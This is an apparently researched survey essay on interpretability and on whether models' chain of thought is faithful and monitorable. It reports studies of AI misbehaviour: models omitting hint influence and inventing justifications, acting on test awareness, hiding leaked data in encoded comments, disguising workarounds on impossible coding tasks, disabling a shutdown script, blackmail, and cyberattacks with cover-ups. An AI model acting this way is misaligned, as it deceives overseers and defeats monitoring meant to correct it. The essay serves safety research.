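*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tried the method on GPT-2 small, using a task that Hanna and colleagues had already analysed. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the correct year is later than 1711. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 units, and its token accuracy of 59% was consistent with Anthropic's results.

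Many of the transcoder's units were clearly related to the task, but they did not behave like the original neurons. The most influential unit for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, particularly those above 60, whatever year was in the prompt, so it could promote 62 even when the first year was 90. Another was active only when the first year was between 6 and 14. The original neurons seem to compare two years, whereas some of the transcoder's units seem to promote certain numbers and others seem to respond only in a narrow range of cases.

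This may be the kind of substitution that mechanistic faithfulness rules out, but the evidence is not conclusive. Goodfire selected the units using a single prompt, so it may have missed those that matter for other years. It also measured each unit's effect in isolation, but several units might make the comparison together. The published circuit for the task is also open to doubt, since it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests.

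### Explanations in ordinary English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the same principle to prose. Their method uses three copies of a language model. One is the model under study. The second, the verbalizer, receives one of its activations and writes a text explanation. The third, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

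FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. If a verbalizer consistently wrote "a recipe for soup" whenever the model was solving an equation, the reconstructor would learn what the phrase stood for. Jethani and colleagues had found such codes in jointly trained selectors and predictors.

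*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a preliminary stage in which the developers trained both networks on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. Training was unstable without this stage, which is also why the main training starts from English. But a summary of the text describes the model's input, not what the model is computing, so the explanations start out plausible but not necessarily faithful.

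The developers' evidence for faithfulness therefore comes from other checks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which researchers had trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motivation. The motivation would be hard for an automated or human auditor to guess because it lay behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors using the method identified it 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had caused it, compared with less than 3% of the time using other interpretability tools. The explanations must have contained some true information about the model, although most attempts still failed.

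Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude recognized safety tests without saying so. The explanations referred to an evaluation in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference shows that the explanations aren't arbitrary. However, a verbalizer that only recognized the style of a test question would produce the same pattern, whether or not Claude had concluded anything from that style.

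Some explanations are false. In one case, the verbalizer's explanation cited phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the text. A reader can catch such a mistake by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and to confirm findings with other methods.

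### Identifying an activation without describing it

Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently, found early evidence of the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which ten arbitrary choices between two wordings could supply.

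*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) looked for private codes in an artificial setting where the correct explanations were known. Verbalizers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently developed them, and the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. The share of statements that the reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true, and two natural changes to the training did not solve the problem. Private codes this strong may not occur in a large language model that starts from English summaries.

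*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much those summaries matter by changing the instructions Claude received for writing them. With the usual instructions, the finished system explained 70% of the variance in the activations of a Qwen model. The proportion of explanations rated plausible rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% when training started from implausible ones, and fell from 21% to 7.6% when it started from plausible ones. Better reconstruction evidently did not make the explanations much more plausible. However, a language model did the rating, and nobody had validated its judgements. The study also used only 20,000 documents for training, compared with 100,000 in the setup it copied.

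Even a reliable verbalizer could lose its value if developers used its output to train the model it explains. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking explanations would encourage activations that produce such explanations.

### Are the neurons legible after all?

With sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders, researchers study a model through a second trained network. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this second network had mostly been unnecessary, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition.

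Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with an improved architecture, keeping the data and model size the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained model. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share. Other apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", later detected "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

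He estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He cautioned that these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

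Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Many of its neurons belong to experts, groups of neurons that the model activates only for some tokens. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and the team tested them in three ways:

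- A language model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations, inserted in place of the real ones, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test improves on OpenAI's 2023 method because it measures how the simulated activations affect the model, which partly answers the criticism from Huang and colleagues. But it covers only strong activations. The first test is easy to pass, since "capital cities" would distinguish passages about Paris from random text just as well as "Paris" would.

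Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Christopher Potts, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' paper, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that it was not a complete solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

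Shone and Dunlap's results support part of his case. They looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The neuron that promotes "John" fits this finding, because it contributes the same word in both contexts. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders.

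Legible neurons would not make the whole network legible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that MLP neurons are probably free of superposition but still expects it in the residual stream, where compression is more useful. The number of neurons is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still grew, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested the 90% figure. Even if it is right, a complete account of how the largest Gemma model produced a single token would have to combine descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

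## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Natural language autoencoders need extra networks to put a model's activations into words. Many language models already write a chain of thought before they answer, and readers tend to take it as the explanation of the answer. Researchers have tested whether it is since 2023, but they have used "faithfulness" to mean at least three different properties of the text.

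### One question with a planted hint

Suppose a model has to say which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus. It correctly answers C. When a researcher adds the line "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is B", the model answers B, so the hint changed the answer.

Researchers who call the model's chain of thought faithful may mean that it discloses every factor that changed the answer, in this case the professor's opinion. They may instead mean that the answer depends on the text, so that deleting or corrupting the text would change the answer. Or they may mean that a reader can use the text to predict what matters about the model's behaviour, such as whether it followed the hint.

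A text can have any of these properties without the others:

| Text before the answer B | Mentions the hint? | Answer without the text | Can an observer tell that the hint mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The professor chose B, so I will too." | yes | B | yes |
| "Small planets spin faster, so it must be Mars." | no | C | no |
| "Jupiter's day is ten hours, the shortest here. B." | no | B | probably |

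The text about the professor mentions the hint, but the model would have answered B without writing anything. The text about small planets doesn't mention the hint, but the answer depends on that text, because the hint led the model to write a bad argument that led to B. The text about Jupiter neither mentions the hint nor affects the answer, but it gives reasons for C and ends with B, so an observer who can see the question would suspect that the hint influenced the answer.

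### Biased prompts

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. In one experiment, they gave models solved examples before the real question and ordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models chose (A) more often on the real question, and their written reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern. On 13 difficult tasks, biased prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points.

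An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets this study as a rejection of a simple causal picture, in which the question produces the text and the text alone produces the answer. Similar prompts led to different answers although none of the texts mentioned the bias, so something other than the text seemed to affect the answer. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because a bias can also act through the text, as in the example about small planets. To rule that out, the researchers would have to show that the texts were alike in every way that affects the answer, not just that none of them mentioned the bias.

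### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and having the model answer from the edited version. They cut the text off early, inserted a mistake, reworded the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same however much text is missing, the model probably had its answer before it started writing.

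The models' answers depended on their written reasoning to very different degrees across tasks. The dependence was highest by some margin on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles), possibly because the models could not do these tasks well without writing. On other tasks, the reasoning mostly had little effect on the answers. The degree of dependence had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. According to Lanham and colleagues, the improvement did not seem to come only from the extra computation that a longer text allows, or from information hidden in its exact wording.

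They also found that on most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their reasoning. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion relied on it most. Bentham and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with other families of models and questioned whether the score measures faithfulness. A model that can already solve a problem gives the same answer with or without the reasoning, so its score may be low just because it is good at the task.

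Removing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes has a serious weakness as a test, because it shows whether the text was necessary for the answer, not whether the text is true. Someone who can add 17 and 25 in her head may still write an accurate account of how she did it, and destroying her notes would not change her answer.

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) tests single answers by replacing everything after a given step with filler. If the answer stays the same, the replaced steps count as unfaithful. By this rule, when a model solves a problem in three steps and then checks its work in two more, the last two steps are unfaithful even if the model really did the checking.

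Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, objected more generally that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs before and after an edit without examining its computation. Like the two sorting programs, two models can give identical results even if only one of them follows the steps it writes down.

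Their objection casts more doubt on good scores than on bad ones. A model's written reasoning could pass every test and still not match its computation. But when a hint has changed an answer and the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer, whatever happened inside the model.

### The hint study of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, disclose their use of hints. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. One type attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another placed it in fake metadata. In a more worrying type, the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer and left the model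 to decide whether to use it.

The disclosure rate covers only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Some of these switches would have happened by chance, so the researchers corrected for how often the model switched to unhinted options. Suppose that, on questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the two remaining options twice. Chance then probably accounts for about 2 of the 30 switches, and the hint for the other 28. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning for 7 of the 30 switches, the rate is 7/28, or 25%.

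| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Worrying hints, such as unauthorized access | 41% | 19% |

The average for Claude means that when a hint changed its answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. It does not mean that three quarters of the reasoning was false. The texts that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Claude disclosed hints less often on harder questions.

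Anthropic then tried to raise the disclosure rate by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where it would have to use its reasoning more. The rate at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting level. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In one case, it reasoned its way to the right answer and then abruptly switched to the hinted one, much like the text about Jupiter. A test that checks whether the model mentions the hint would count this reasoning as a failure, although a reader could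 see from the switch that something was wrong.

Anthropic acknowledged that planted hints are artificial and that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to reveal how it reached its answer.

### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, and step-by-step written reasoning may not record them. They also found that 244 of 1,000 papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models.

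The hint experiments support the warning against trusting a model's written reasoning without checking it. They don't show how often that reasoning misleads people in ordinary use, where questions rarely come with planted hints. The count of papers shows that the practice is common, but a particular paper might still have good evidence that the reasoning it studied was faithful.

A few weeks later, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) was more optimistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that nobody should take a model's written reasoning at face value, but asked whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR argued that most safety analyses do not require the reasoning to be faithful in every situation. It suggested treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use for memory and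 planning, and studying how they use it.

METR repeated the hint experiments with hints too complicated for the models to use without working through them in writing. The models then almost always wrote out that work. METR also built a detector that could often identify from the text that a model had used a hint, even without an explicit acknowledgment.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning is informative when a task requires it. It is weaker evidence for decisions that require no working out, such as following a professor's advice. The detector's success is also limited evidence, because its designers knew which kind of influence to look for, and an unexpected one would be harder to find.

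Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argued that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any short account of a transformer's computation must omit most of it. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, many of the supposedly unfaithful texts counted as faithful under other tests, and for some models more than half did. The models also mentioned hints much more often when they could use more computation to answer.

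The distinction is useful, but some omissions are still failures. Someone who read only the argument that small planets spin faster would expect the model to choose Mars even without the hint, but it wouldn't. A text that omits the deciding factor leads readers to a false prediction, as the bank's letter about low income did. Favourable results on other tests don't make up for this failure, because a text can pass a test of dependence and still omit the hint.

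Barez and colleagues denied that a model's written reasoning can be trusted as an explanation, while METR claimed that an observer can still learn a great deal from it. These claims are mostly different, and both can be right.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Much safety research has since moved to METR's question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and other organisations, and included Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

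The argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so a model that planned something complicated would probably have to leave traces of the plan in it.

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The observer may use the chain of thought, the actions or both. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed the company's tests, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced that December. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of test:

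- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model wrote code that cheats to pass a test.

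The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears a case that doesn't. If a monitor flags 80% of the answers that a hint influenced and clears 90% of the others, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0.

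This resembles forward simulation, except that the monitor predicts one property of the behaviour instead of the model's output. It also turns a philosophical dispute into a measurement that different laboratories can repeat. OpenAI has released data and code so that other developers can report their own results.

But a text can be monitorable or faithful without being both. The text about Jupiter does not explain the answer B, yet it would help a monitor detect the hint. A completely accurate text might be too obscure for a monitor to understand. The monitorability score also depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

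### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both. It varied what the monitor could see and compared reasoning texts of similar length:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
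|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long texts |
| Actions and final answers only | higher |
| Both | lower at most lengths |

Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and answers. For both models, longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter texts, which were sometimes empty and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, including one with impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when the texts were long.

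In two tests, a gap remained between Astra's written reasoning and what influenced its answers. One test involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning omitted that influence and presented what looked like an independent argument. Turpin and colleagues had found the same kind of omission three years earlier in much weaker models.

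In the health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so monitors that saw only the answers did better with Astra. This suggests that a model's private reasoning is not always franker than its answer to the user.

Some of the other differences are weak evidence about openness. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures while writing a conference report. Astra got the higher action-only score because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of lines. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI did not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it makes the text harder to interpret. Elsewhere,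 the differences came from mistakes by the monitor or from disagreements with the grader that supplied the correct labels.

### Models that need to write less

OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without reasoning in writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer. The question only requires recalling a name, but the example shows that what a model writes before its answer can be irrelevant to that answer.

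METR's argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, there are fewer of these tasks. For the other tasks, the written reasoning becomes less informative about how the model reached its answer, even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control the form and content of their reasoning when told to. Performance without reasoning improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI described both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become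 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, the decline is hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is one of the main things developers want from initial training. The post also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes a token.

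Training can damage written reasoning more directly. If a grader sees the reasoning and rewards only what looks acceptable, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this could give a misleading picture of current models, and that later models could learn the same habit if developers start their training from such texts. Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, according to the same post. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, so avoiding such pressure is evidently not enough to preserve monitorability.

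### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model does not always put into words its awareness that someone is grading it, and that its reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anyone relying on the text would therefore miss some cases of this awareness and might misunderstand others.

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for awareness that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of safety audits and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it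 made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

These percentages measure how often the model seemed to act on its awareness, not how often its reasoning text revealed that awareness, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's monitorability scores. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Looking inside the model avoids relying on its written reasoning, but it depends on the accuracy of the interpretability tools, and written explanations of activations can also be false.

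## Whether an explanation should be judged by its usefulness

Tests of faithfulness often disagree, and for a large language model nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. Some researchers have therefore proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as catching a model's mistakes or changing its behaviour. Usefulness is easier to check than faithfulness, but an explanation can be useful without being true.

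### A helpful heat map that is false

Jacovi and Goldberg used an imaginary system to illustrate how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system draws a heat map over the text a model has read. When the model's answer is right, it highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users trust the model more when the explanation looks sensible, so they do better at their task with the heat maps than without them. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

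Suppose the model chooses between two labels and is right 80% of the time, and the user has no other way to check it. Without the heat maps, the user's best option is to accept every answer and be right 80% of the time. With them, a user who reverses the answer whenever the map highlights punctuation is always right. But the same maps would not help someone who wanted to change the model's answer by editing the text, because they are false explanations and the words they highlight are chosen at random.

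The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that any correlation between the explanations' apparent plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. A system like this could pass the test in Akula and Zhu's experiment, in which people used heat maps to judge an image classifier's reliability.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

The best-known case for judging interpretability by its results is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

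The team recommends that each project have a "North Star", a real goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can rarely study such a goal directly because the future models don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, an experiment on today's models with an objective result. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal.

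The team's main reason was that researchers easily fool themselves. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in hindsight couldn't say what a lower reconstruction error meant or how low the error needed to be. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, including some on which they did badly. The team also listed obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including superposition and self-repair, the kind of compensation that the backup name movers provided in GPT-2 small.

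Its leading example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. A new Claude model had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing them. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, some misbehaviour returned. They did this without fully explaining how the model recognized tests, and the best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts.

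Google DeepMind acknowledges that steering in such experiments might cause the misbehaviour as a side effect instead of revealing what the model would do outside a test. Lindsey's team also found that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, yet did not make it more likely to resort to blackmail. Researchers can check whether a direction stops the model from mentioning tests, but directions that pass this check can lead them to different conclusions about how the model would behave outside a test. They can't settle this by choosing the direction that produces the most misbehaviour, because the amount of misbehaviour is what they are trying to measure.

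Some proxy tasks test whether an explanation is true. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue these sentences fairly well once it had the first word. The researchers suspected that the base model was already able to backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

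A purely imaginary explanation would probably fail that test. But the result shows only that better timing is enough to produce part of the improvement, since training may also have changed the reasoning model in other ways.

The team prefers the simplest method that works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or permit the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they stopped investigating. This is good evidence against a fixed determination to keep running, but a model that resisted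 only when its instructions gave it an excuse would have behaved the same way.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but not at giving complete or precise explanations. It therefore chooses goals that don't require high-confidence explanations. For example, it would rather work out whether a model was scheming or confused in one incident than try to prove that the model never schemes. It calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

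### Actionability as a criterion

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar criterion for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. They grade actionability by concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps.

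Model editing, which alters particular weights to change what a model has stored, scores highly on both. It built on earlier research that described MLPs as a kind of memory but recommended no specific action. Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory research essential, including early work on circuits, and don't ask every study to produce something immediately usable.

Under their checklist, researchers should name a problem and an audience, propose an action, carry it out themselves, and test it on large models with realistic data. A successful method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting, work across different settings, have a targeted effect without damaging the model's other abilities, and give its audience useful explanations. Interpretability methods often fail to beat the standard alternatives. In a benchmark of ways to steer language models, prompting and further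 training frequently did better.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that applying a finding provides evidence that it reflects the model's real behaviour and not a quirk of the analysis. Whether it does depends on the application. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can change a model's output by a route that the model does not normally use, so a successful edit does not prove that the explanation behind it was right.

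The punctuation heat map would score well on both of their scales. "Reverse the answer when the map highlights punctuation" is an exact instruction, and an experiment would show that it works. Their definition excludes the heat map only if an insight has to be true, and neither scale measures truth. One of their examples is a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. An explanation that helped the radiologist spot wrong diagnoses would be useful, but it might not show whether the diagnosis depends on those features.

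### The case for full understanding

Other researchers still hope to understand networks completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this goal to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Leo Gao defended the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

The case is strongest when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. A model that wants to help and one that only pretends to while people are watching might act identically in every test and differ only internally, like the two sorting programs. Orgad and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They hold that interpretability is necessary to fully establish that a model is aligned, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve.

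In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that researchers usually can't predict what a major discovery will be good for, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The same reader complained that much of AI safety research had become "marginalist", aiming to reduce risk a little instead of solving the problem, but considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. A third noted that open-ended curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers.

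The example of Newton and Darwin is more about how to choose projects than how to judge explanations. Newton's theory made predictions that astronomers could check, so it would have passed the kind of validation that Google DeepMind's team recommends. The team also suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a prediction to test. The objection is stronger against that time limit, since a deep theory could easily take longer to produce anything testable.

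The blog post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how methods are scored. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than prompting but have to beat it on the same task. The methods that survive are therefore those that beat prompting, whether or not they produced any understanding. The post gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails both as understanding and as a practical tool. This understates their practical value, since auditors did better with them than with other interpretability tools.

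Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error. Its estimate of the odds that this work will succeed could change. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, one of the obstacles on the team's list is much smaller than it seemed. He recommends studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale. Even if that works, self-repair would still make the effect of removing a component hard to interpret.

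The idea has attracted commercial interest. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (The Information, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued full understanding of networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does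 basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

One of Lindsey's reasons is a concern that models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have launched cyberattacks on real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

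These reasons are about urgency, and they would apply even if researchers could eventually understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's decision, by contrast, rested partly on disappointment with the progress of ambitious work. Anthropic still aims to understand language models, and describes its goal as being able to explain their behaviour, for instance when a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

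The new priorities make explanations harder to check. If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can compare the text with an interpretability tool's output. Lindsey's team wants to find reasoning that the model never writes down, which leaves no text for this comparison.

### When nobody can check the answer

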